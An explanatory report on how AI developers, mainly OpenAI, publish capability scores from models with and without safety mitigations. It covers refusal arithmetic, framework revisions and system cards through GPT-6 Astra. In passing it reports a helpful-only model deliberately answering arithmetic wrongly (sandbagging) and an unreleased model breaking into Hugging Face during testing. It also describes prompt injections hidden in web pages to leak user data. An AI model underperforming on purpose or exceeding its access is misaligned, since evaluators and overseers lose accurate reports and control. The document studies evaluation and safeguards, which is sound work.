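# How consistently AI developers report model capabilities before safety mitigations

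## What is a pre-mitigation result, and what can it show?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Released models have usually been trained to refuse such requests, so developers have to choose which version to test. A *pre-mitigation result* is a score from a version without refusal training or any other safeguard that would stop it from attempting the task. A *post-mitigation result* is a score from a model or product with its safeguards in place. *Safeguards* are all measures that limit harm: refusal training, *classifiers* (separate models that check inputs or outputs and can block them), account monitoring, limits on access, and the security of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy).

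If developers publish such scores, they do so in a *system card*, the document that accompanies a model and describes its testing and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or a safety report. The tests usually follow from a *safety framework*, the developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities to look for and how to respond if it finds them. A framework sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each have a safety framework.

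### What a dangerous-capability test measures

Many impressive capabilities are harmless. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. For example, a person may have a laboratory and the right materials but not know why a procedure keeps failing. A model that can find the fault removes that obstacle. Developers can't safely test the whole path, so they test parts of it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to define the level of capability at which misuse could occur and then tie that level to a measurable score.

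OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one such test, with 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed for laboratory work with dangerous agents. The most common expert answer to each question is right 80% of the time, and OpenAI uses that figure as its warning threshold. Tests of hacking ability are often puzzles in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and recover a hidden string of text.

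Much of the work in testing a model is *elicitation*, which means drawing out its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In the hacking tests in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the model had 12 attempts at each puzzle and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI still treats such results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find better prompts or tools.

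A refusal normally counts as a failure because it contains neither the right letter nor the hidden string that grading checks for. This is a reasonable way to measure how useful a product is, but it is a poor measure of what the underlying model could do. On the 60 laboratory questions, Astra scored 63.33% (38 questions). OpenAI then searched the answers for refusals and "safe completions", which are replies that deliberately leave part of the question unanswered, and counted them all as correct. This raised the score to 90.00% (54 questions), so how these 16 additional questions are scored determines whether the model falls below or above the 80% line.

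### The versions a developer can test

A *base model* is a model that has finished pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. It has not been trained to follow instructions, so a low score may reflect little more than poor prompting. It may also already have some safety measures. For o1, OpenAI removed some sensitive weapons-related material from the training data, and any version built on the same pre-training lacks that material too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) places safety training itself inside the first stage. In *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics problems, and some of those models then often refused harmful requests anyway.

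Pre-mitigation results usually come from a *helpful-only model*, a version that follows requests and either never had harmlessness training or had it removed by the developer. The *release candidate*, which OpenAI also calls a launch candidate, is the safety-trained version the developer intends to ship.

The deployed product adds further mitigations to the release candidate, and the same model can ship with different ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the general-use configuration, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A post-mitigation score for "the model" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer states which mitigations were on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, ran its capability tests with the production classifiers off and took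 several of its scores from a pre-release version that still refused some questions. Those scores are post-mitigation with respect to refusal training, but they do not measure the deployed product.

Developers sometimes have to build a separate model to get a pre-mitigation result, because the released model had no stage before safety training began. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train a model for several goals at once, including refusal. If every batch of training examples contains both requests to fulfil and requests to decline, no checkpoint is both fully helpful and free of refusals, so the developer has to build a helpful-only model for the test. OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" o1 was likewise a research model with different post-training from the released one. Under OpenAI's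 *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the test version should have a "negligible rate" of safety refusals, which may require a separate variant.

### The arithmetic of refusals

Suppose a helpful-only model solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the released model has the same underlying ability but refuses 40 of the 100. If refusals count as failures, the released model scores between 30 and 60, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have solved.

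For example, a helpful-only model might solve 70 of 100 tasks, while the released version refuses 40 but otherwise performs the same. If the refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the released version solves 70% of the 60 tasks it attempts, for a score of 42. If it refuses only tasks it could solve, the score falls to 30. If it refuses all 30 tasks it would have failed, plus 10 it would have solved, the score is 60. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks that the helpful-only version solves and *r* the share that the released version refuses, the released score lies between *p* − *r* (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *p* and 1 − *r*. If the refusals are unrelated to difficulty, it is *p*(1 − *r*).

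Evaluators have two common ways to correct for this. OpenAI counts refusals as successes. SecureBio drops the refused questions and reports accuracy on the rest. Applied to the example, where the true ability is 70, they give:

| Which tasks the model refuses | Raw score | Refusals counted as successes | Refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tasks it could solve | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Tasks unrelated to difficulty | 42 | 82 | 70% |
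| All the tasks it would fail, and 10 others | 60 | 100 | 100% |

Counting refusals as successes never gives less than the true 70, because the released model loses successes only by refusing tasks. The adjusted score is therefore an upper bound, but it rises when a model refuses more, even if the model is no more able. OpenAI acknowledges this for Astra and attributes some very large jumps mostly to safety training rather than new capability. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* gives the same explanation. Excluding refusals avoids this inflation and recovers the true figure when refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Otherwise, the result can be too high or too low.

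In practice, models seldom refuse at random. When biology experts compared o1's answers with those of human specialists, OpenAI left the safety-trained versions out of the overall win rates because those versions consistently refused on certain stages of the weapons process. Refusals also depend on how questions are worded. Bowen and colleagues put multiple-choice chemistry questions to four commercial models and found almost no refusals. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10–15% of these, and GPT-4o with about half. So *r* depends on the test as much as on the model, and pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores may be nearly the same on a test whose questions look harmless.

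A reader can't tell from a post-mitigation score alone how capable a model is without its safeguards. A published score of 42 could come from a model that refuses nothing and solves 42 tasks, from the model in the example, or from one that could solve 84 but refuses half the tasks it is given. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Anthropic reported that without safeguards the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most of the company's cybersecurity tests. With safeguards, the two performed comparably. A reader who saw only the results with safeguards would have missed the gain.

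### What the gap between the two scores shows

In the worked example, the gap is 28 points (70 minus 42). If the two versions differ only in their refusals, the gap measures how much ability the safety training withholds from someone who asks the test questions as written. But the versions may differ in other ways, which could also affect the gap.

Refusals can only lower a score, so they can't explain why a safety-trained version sometimes outscores its helpful-only counterpart. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, pre-mitigation o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 6%, and the safety-trained o1 beat it by 8%. In a game where the model plays a con artist, the safety-trained o1 obtained payments slightly more often than the pre-mitigation version, though it took less money in total. For Astra, OpenAI reported 0.40 for the main model and 0.35 for a helpful-only one on predicting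 how mutations change a human protein. On predicting which coronaviruses enter which mammalian cells, the main model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only one 0.45. Differences this small may be noise, or they may come from the separate training of the two versions, and the scores alone can't show which.

There is better evidence that helpful-only training changes more than refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes an internal helpful-only GPT-4o that recommended suicide to users unprompted, probably as a side effect of how it was trained. The fellowship researchers examined several existing helpful-only models, including three versions of Claude, and found that the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts. When given a goal that a good score would obstruct, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately got simple arithmetic wrong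 much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5. If a helpful-only model refuses or deliberately underperforms on the real tests, its pre-mitigation score is too low, and the gap between the pre- and post-mitigation scores understates what the safety training withholds.

The arithmetic test was artificial, so it does not show that helpful-only models deliberately underperform on biology tests. Developers can check for this directly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of one such check, in which a second model graded 1,000 randomly drawn transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. When Bowen and colleagues retrained openly available Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, refusals fell sharply while accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry held steady. A helpful-only version therefore seems to be a fair stand-in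 on tests of factual recall. For long tasks, where a model has to plan and persist, that assumption needs more support than the fact that the two versions share a name.

The gap also provides little information about determined misuse. Capability tests ask questions plainly, but someone trying to build a weapon will rephrase a request, invent a cover story, split the request into harmless-looking parts and try again. Such *jailbreaks* require a different kind of test. The Google DeepMind paper distinguishes dangerous-capability tests, which show whether safeguards are necessary, from red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to see whether they are sufficient. In one of its jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI allows the attacker multiple attempts and credits the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much stricter than an ordinary refusal rate, because a model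 with a 99% chance of resisting each of 100 independent attempts has only about a 37% chance of resisting them all. Refusals, however reliable, offer no protection once someone steals the weights or retrains the model, so the pre-mitigation score remains useful even when the safeguards look strong.

A refusal can also hide a lack of ability. In July 2026, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was far from able to run an online influence campaign by itself in a test, while the fully trained model refused. An outsider who saw only the refusal could not have known how limited the model's ability was.

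### Five patterns of reporting

Developers' reporting falls into five patterns. The examples below come from a March 2025 survey by Bowen and colleagues and describe past models rather than any developer's current practice.

| Pattern | What the developer publishes | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for the same model on the same test | OpenAI's o1 |
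| Pre-mitigation only | Results from a helpful-only or similar version, with no counterpart under safeguards | Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 |
| Post-mitigation only | Results from the safety-trained model or the product | Google's Gemini 1.5 |
| Verdict without figures | A conclusion about the risk, with no score behind it | Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| Nothing | Neither a result nor a conclusion on dangerous capabilities | DeepSeek-V3 |

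The patterns apply to individual tests, so one system card can contain several. OpenAI's o1 card has paired results for the con-artist game, but only pre-mitigation results for political persuasion, because the safety-trained version refused to take part. A refusal-adjusted score such as Astra's 90.00% still counts as post-mitigation only, because it is estimated from the release model's answers and no helpful-only model was tested.

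Anthropic's reporting on Claude 3 and 3.5 is close to the border between two patterns. Anthropic tested what it called a "low-refusal" version, without defining how low, and reported whether the models had crossed set thresholds. It gave few details, but readers can at least tell what kind of model it tested. Meta's statement on chemical and biological weapons for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence saying that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors. Bowen and colleagues could not tell from it whether the tested model had its safeguards on.

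## What did OpenAI's 2025 framework revision change about reporting?

When OpenAI tested o1 in 2024, its safety framework required the same dangerous-capability tests with and without safeguards. The April 2025 revision dropped the requirement to repeat the tests with safeguards. It kept the aim of testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, and added a commitment to publish some information about the results. Neither version of the framework requires OpenAI to publish results for the same test both with and without safeguards.

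### The scorecard of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* took effect on 18 December 2023. It covered four main categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to acquire resources or copy itself. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once without mitigations and once with them, and enter both ratings on a frequently updated scorecard.

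The levels described what a model could help people do. For CBRN weapons, OpenAI (2023) rated a model "medium" if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. A model was "high" if it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

OpenAI committed to "run the same evaluations" for both ratings, on different versions of the model. To get the pre-mitigation rating, it would test base models with carefully tailored prompts, as well as versions with further training for the particular kind of misuse and no mitigations at all. It would repeat these tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. For the post-mitigation rating, it would run the tests again once the mitigations were in place. Three decisions depended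 on the results:

| Decision | Rating that governed it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the model's weights | Pre-mitigation | Harden security by the time a model reaches "high" |
| Deployment | Post-mitigation | Deploy only at "medium" or below |
| Further development | Post-mitigation | Continue only at "high" or below, apart from work that improves safety |

In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, a newly trained model rates "high" for persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release and secures the weights against theft by, for example, foreign disinformation groups. Mitigations then lower the post-mitigation rating to "medium", so OpenAI can deploy the model. The stricter security still applies because the pre-mitigation rating is still "high".

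The beta also contained a sample scorecard with invented ratings and placeholders for the percentages. In one entry, the model completes some share of freelance jobs with assistance, and mitigations reduce that share to 0%. If OpenAI had published a completed scorecard like this for every model, readers would have had results from before and after mitigations for at least some tests.

But OpenAI did not clearly promise to publish the scorecard. The introduction lists it as one of the document's three sections, in which OpenAI "will indicate our current assessments" of risk. The document was public, so readers could reasonably have expected the ratings to be public too. However, the only rule on who would see the reports and decisions covers "internal visibility" for OpenAI's board and staff, with redactions where needed. OpenAI did promise that qualified, independent third parties would audit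 the scorecard evaluations.

### Two reports in place of the scorecard

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, introduced Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, one of twelve key changes listed in its appendix. OpenAI says these reports parallel Anthropic's policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, describes Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'". But a Capabilities Report replaces only half of the scorecard, because it has no rating for the model with safeguards on.

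The *Capabilities Report* starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results and any observations that affect how to read them, then submit them to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group also considers other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score alone does not establish that the model has crossed the threshold.

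The *Safeguards Report* covers the measures that OpenAI plans for a particular deployment. It contains:

- the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, each matched to specific safeguards and security controls;
- details of how well those safeguards work;
- an assessment of the risk that remains;
- any notable limitations of this information.

By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a user might cause such harm by getting past its refusals with a jailbreak. OpenAI could respond with refusal training and a classifier, and measure how often expert testers defeat both with a given amount of time and money. OpenAI also suggests measuring how accurately its monitoring detects misuse, how long staff take to fix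 a newly discovered jailbreak, and whether testers can create many accounts unnoticed.

None of these measurements is on the same scale as a capability test. If a helpful-only model solves 70 of 100 tasks, and testers need 40 hours to find a jailbreak in the released product, subtracting one number from the other is meaningless. The Safety Advisory Group may learn much more about risk from the two reports together than it did from the old scorecard, but the reports don't give the gap between two scores that paired reporting provides.

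A new model doesn't always need a new Safeguards Report. The framework applies to deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks "are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments may need little new safeguard testing.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. The leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation, although OpenAI's board can reverse its decisions. Employees may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. OpenAI may publish either report, but the framework does not require it to.

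### Fewer levels and fewer categories

Version 2 drops the "low" and "medium" levels and keeps two thresholds, High and Critical, which now describe a model's capability instead of its risk. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical capability if it could create an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

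OpenAI said it removed the lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This fairly describes the beta's rules. "Medium" was the ceiling for deployment, but nothing changed when a model moved from "low" to "medium", and OpenAI can express the same ceiling as "below High".

The lower levels did inform readers, though. Under the beta, a model that began to give experts meaningful help with known biological threats would have moved from "low" to "medium". In Version 2, the High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, so that model and one that helps nobody are both below High. To see progress below that threshold, readers now need the underlying scores.

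The change from risk to capability also removes the post-mitigation level. OpenAI points out in the change log that safeguards can make a model less dangerous without making it less capable. A High model therefore remains High after OpenAI adds safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the remaining risk is small enough.

OpenAI also reduced the number of categories it tests for each covered deployment. These "Tracked Categories" are now biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria, and now handles it through other policies. Nuclear and radiological threats became a "Research Category", as did long-range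 autonomy, autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance on tests ("sandbagging") and the undermining of safeguards. For Research Categories, OpenAI promises only to share summaries of its findings "where feasible".

### Testing a version that seldom refuses

Version 2 keeps the main principle behind pre-mitigation testing. OpenAI's evaluations are meant to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. It therefore aims to test a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", using a separate version if necessary, along with the most capable system settings and the best available scaffolds (software and tools that help the model carry out tasks).

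OpenAI's rule depends on the refusal rate on its own capability tests. If the release candidate answers nearly every question on a test, as commercial models did on the multiple-choice chemistry questions from Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI can use that model for the test and still follow the rule. A reader who knows only that OpenAI followed Version 2 therefore can't assume that a published score came from a helpful-only model.

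The new rule is also less demanding than the old one on further training. In the beta, OpenAI said it would test versions trained for the specific type of misuse. In Version 2, the testing effort depends on the access attackers are likely to have, and the framework gives further training as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. This distinction is reasonable for ordinary misuse, because outsiders can't freely retrain a model if OpenAI keeps its weights secret. But testing without further training shows less about what a thief could do with stolen weights.

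### What OpenAI promises to publish

Section 5.2 of Version 2 is the main commitment to publish results. For "major deployments", OpenAI says it will release four kinds of information:

- the scope of the testing;
- capability evaluations for each Tracked Category;
- its reasons for the deployment decision;
- any other context about the model that was decisive.

If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards it has put in place. It may redact or summarise results and safeguards "where necessary", for example to protect safety or intellectual property.

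This is a real addition to the beta, because OpenAI would break the commitment if it released a major model and published nothing about its dangerous capabilities. But the wording doesn't require OpenAI to say which version of the model produced each score, and because OpenAI may summarise the results, it could sometimes give a conclusion without a figure. For a model below the High threshold, Section 5.2 doesn't require any information about safeguards.

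OpenAI could satisfy the clause with pre-mitigation scores alone, and the rest of the framework suggests that it would. The capability evaluations should already come from a version of the model that seldom refuses. OpenAI no longer has to repeat them with the safeguards on, so the rules no longer require post-mitigation scores. Its change log describes the new method as "moving beyond the flawed approach" of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model.

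The clause on "marginal risk" contains a separate duty to inform the public. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

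The revision weakened the promise of outside audits. Under Version 2, OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and if such testing is "available and feasible". Neither this change nor the new commitment to publish appears among the twelve items in the change log, which OpenAI presents as a list of key changes.

In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI made a broader promise to keep publishing its "Preparedness findings" with every frontier model release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1 and several others. "Findings" is a looser word than "reports", and OpenAI did not specify a format.

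### Why OpenAI changed the rules

OpenAI's main reason was that it expected to depend on safeguards much more. Its tests had so far shown that, even with no safeguards, its most advanced models could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. As long as that was true, a pre-mitigation result was enough to justify a release, and it didn't matter much how OpenAI measured its safeguards. By April 2025, OpenAI believed it was close to building models that could pose such risks without safeguards. It would then need evidence that the safeguards could withstand people trying to defeat them.

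A repeated capability test is poor evidence of whether safeguards work, because it does not include jailbreaks and many safeguards do not affect the score. For example, if OpenAI offers a strong hacking model only to security firms it has vetted, the model solves as many test puzzles as before, although far fewer criminals can use it. The beta framework already counted restricted access as a mitigation, so its method of measurement could not have captured the effect of some mitigations it recommended.

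This is a good argument against using post-mitigation scores to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. It is a weaker argument against collecting the scores at all, because they still measure how much help an ordinary user gets from a direct request. The framework does not prevent OpenAI from running both kinds of test.

OpenAI's other main reason was that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it wanted automated tests that could keep pace. It planned occasional deep dives to check that those tests still measured the right things. It wanted methods that would last, so it also gave less priority to the yearly safety drills in the beta and relied on continuous red teaming instead.

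### Stein-Perlman's assessment

Zach Stein-Perlman wrote one of the more detailed outside reviews, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which also appeared in the newsletter of AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices. He thought the new structure was more sensible and reflected clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together. He agreed with OpenAI about the repeated tests and called the old approach "totally inadequate" because users can jailbreak the model. He also welcomed the attention to risks from misaligned models inside the company, which the beta had covered in one sentence.

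Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. The standard for a High model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. He objected that this would be the right standard for any level of capability, so it specifies very little about what OpenAI must do. The framework also lists several claims that could support a decision to deploy, including that users can't get past the model's refusals and that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm. OpenAI needs only "one or more" of these claims for each path to harm, and does not state how strong the evidence must be.

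OpenAI has a partial answer in Section 4.1, where it says it will choose a way to measure each safeguard and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. But the framework doesn't give these thresholds, and Section 5.2 doesn't specifically require OpenAI to publish them. If OpenAI reports that testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, readers can't tell whether the company considers that a success. I find Stein-Perlman's criticism convincing on this point.

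 His complaint therefore applies to reporting as much as to safety.

Stein-Perlman called the commitment to publish "nice", but he expected OpenAI to keep sharing roughly the same information, which he considered inadequate on tests and elicitation. He also noted that the commitment covers only Tracked Categories. It therefore excludes long-range autonomy, even though that ability may determine whether OpenAI needs safeguards against a misaligned model. He called the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest" because he believed OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. He also accused OpenAI of ignoring the beta's commitment to test versions trained for specific misuse.

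Stein-Perlman also objected to OpenAI treating its capability scores as a lower bound, arguing that the purpose of the tests is to establish an upper bound. A developer can estimate an upper bound by adding a safety margin for future improvements in elicitation, but OpenAI does not mention such a margin. For example, if a model scores 75% on a test with a threshold of 80%, a margin of ten points would put it above the threshold.

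### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in Version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. In early August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It did so because of the Astra finding and because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

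OpenAI designated Astra as Critical before it released the new framework. It announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the post's link to the Preparedness Framework still led to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework, so this was not strictly a broken promise. However, OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time under a framework that did not yet specify the safeguards for that level.

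OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to Version 2 by early December 2026. Its newsroom page, *Safety*, listed no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI also continued to use the existing levels, rating GPT-6 Cyber Critical when it released the model in November, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The Russian outlet explained the rating as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, which matches Version 2, whereas the beta had set the bar at "all software projects".

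Version 2 therefore still appears to govern what OpenAI reports, alongside a separate Frontier Governance Framework that addresses legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The announced rewrite could change Section 5.2, but the reasons OpenAI gave in August concerned monitoring, containment and the control of models during training, not the publication of test results.

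## What has OpenAI published for each model generation?

OpenAI published results from dangerous-capability tests for every model in the table below, but the version it tested kept changing. In late 2024 and early 2025, it often reported "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" scores side by side. From April 2025 it called the two versions "helpful-only" models and "launch candidates", and from July 2025 it published much more about its safeguards. Paired results became less common after that, although the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra still has some.

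In the table, "mixed" means that the reporting pattern varies from test to test.

| Model | Date of card | Version tested | Reporting pattern | Evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Model before mitigations, including a research version without refusals | Mainly pre-mitigation | Tests of refusals and voice safeguards |
| o1 | December 2024 | Pre-mitigation research model; near-final safety-trained model | Mixed, often paired | Refusal tests; success rates of outside jailbreak attempts |
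| o3-mini | January 2025 | Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models | Mixed, often paired | Refusal and jailbreak tests |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models | Mixed, often paired | Success rate of attacks hidden in web pages, before and after mitigations |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models | Mixed, often paired | Refusal and jailbreak tests |
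| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Helpful-only models; launch candidates | Mixed, sometimes paired | Refusal and jailbreak tests; accuracy of a biology monitor |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Launch model, with helpful-only training as one elicitation method | Mixed | Accuracy of two classifiers; expert red teaming; account enforcement |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Released model; version fine-tuned for misuse | Mixed | Refusal and jailbreak tests |
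| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Launch model, with helpful-only training as one elicitation method | Mixed | Two-stage monitoring; red teaming |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Released models, with refusals counted as successes | Mainly post-mitigation | Refusal tests; classifiers |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Release model; helpful-only model for some biology tests | Mixed, paired for most Critical-level biology | Refusal, jailbreak and monitoring tests; results with and without cyber restrictions |
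| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Released models | Mainly post-mitigation | Refusal and jailbreak tests |

### The paired scores for o1

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI rated the pre-mitigation model as low risk in three categories and borderline medium for persuasion. The o1 system card, published four months later, gives separate scores for the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models on many tests.

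One of these tests is ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a set of 108 questions about laboratory procedures. Each question describes a published procedure with a serious error added, along with the failed result. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test for comparison. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 57%.

Pre-mitigation o1 beat GPT-4o by 6% on this test, and the safety-trained o1 beat it by 8%. If these are percentage points, the two versions are 2 points apart, or about two questions. Chance alone could easily move a score by 5 points on a test of this length, so the gap is no evidence that safety training suppressed any ability here. That is expected, because fixing a published procedure is ordinary laboratory work, which safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse. On BioLP-Bench, a similar test, OpenAI reported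 that both versions scored 33–34%, slightly below the experts' average of 38.4%.

OpenAI did not publish both pre- and post-mitigation scores for more sensitive questions. It asked 46 biology experts to compare the models' answers on creating biological threats with answers from human experts. Pre-mitigation o1 won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out. OpenAI gave no matching totals for the safety-trained model because of that model's refusals, although the gap between the two would have been informative.

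OpenAI also asked its models to find the Ebola virus's genetic sequence in a public database. The safety-trained version of o1-preview succeeded 100% of the time and the pre-mitigation version 0%, so refusals can't explain the gap. It could come from the two versions' different training or from the small number of attempts OpenAI made with each. Both versions of the later o1 scored 83%. OpenAI describes the figures as success rates over ten attempts, but ten attempts can't produce a rate of 83%.

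OpenAI also rated o1's overall risk before and after mitigations, as its first framework required, and both ratings were "medium". The Safety Advisory Group kept the post-mitigation ratings the same as the pre-mitigation ones "to err on the side of caution". This was prudent, but it meant that the post-mitigation ratings did not show how well the mitigations worked.

### Doubts about the version OpenAI tested

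The "post-mitigation" o1 in the card was a near-final model, not exactly the one OpenAI released. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the card's tests were largely not run on o1. He also thought the model's scores on many of the preparedness tests were too low to take seriously. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* also objects to testing near-final models, but credits OpenAI with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

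An outside test in the card supports the concern about low scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, tested an earlier version of o1 on long computer tasks. With METR's basic scaffold, o1 did worse than a publicly available model. After METR adapted the scaffold, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because of incorrect tool use. Poor elicitation can make a score far too low even for a version without refusals.

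### The other cards under the first framework

OpenAI kept the two labels for its next three major models. The *o3-mini System Card* rated the pre-mitigation model medium for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. In February 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion and CBRN.

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, which covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports, uses the same labels for a different kind of test. It reports how often prompt injections succeeded before and after mitigations. These are instructions hidden in a web page and meant to make the tool leak a user's data. To mitigate them, OpenAI trained the model to resist the attacks and stopped it from constructing arbitrary web addresses, which could carry stolen data.

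Paired results are more useful here than for a repeated biology exam because the test includes the attack. A lower success rate after the mitigations is therefore direct evidence that they work.

### What happened to the two columns

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* appeared on 16 April 2025, the day after Version 2 of the framework, and was the first card published under it. OpenAI (2025) no longer had to test a model both with and without safeguards, but it still did so in several evaluations. It replaced the label "pre-mitigation" with "helpful-only" and "post-mitigation" with "launch candidate", and it dropped the two overall risk ratings.

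OpenAI kept ProtocolQA and added results for models that could browse the web. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the experts' consensus, which OpenAI now gave as 54%. Only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat the experts' median of 42%. The launch candidates' results alone would not have shown that any version of o3 could do this.

The gap was much clearer on long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% at every stage, while the launch candidates consistently refused all operational planning steps. OpenAI also tested models with and without refusals on simulated network attacks. So it continued paired reporting after changing its framework, at least at first.

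The range of chemical and biological tests shrank from o1 to o3. The o1 card lists ten, but only four of them are in the o3 card. OpenAI dropped BioLP-Bench, the expert comparisons, the database tasks and three others.

In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI kept ProtocolQA and the term "helpful-only". It also added TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions based on procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These procedures are not online, so a model can't have memorised them.

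By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped giving a helpful-only score for ProtocolQA. It reported that Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes. Both scores come from the same safety-trained model, unlike the similar-looking pair in the o1 card.

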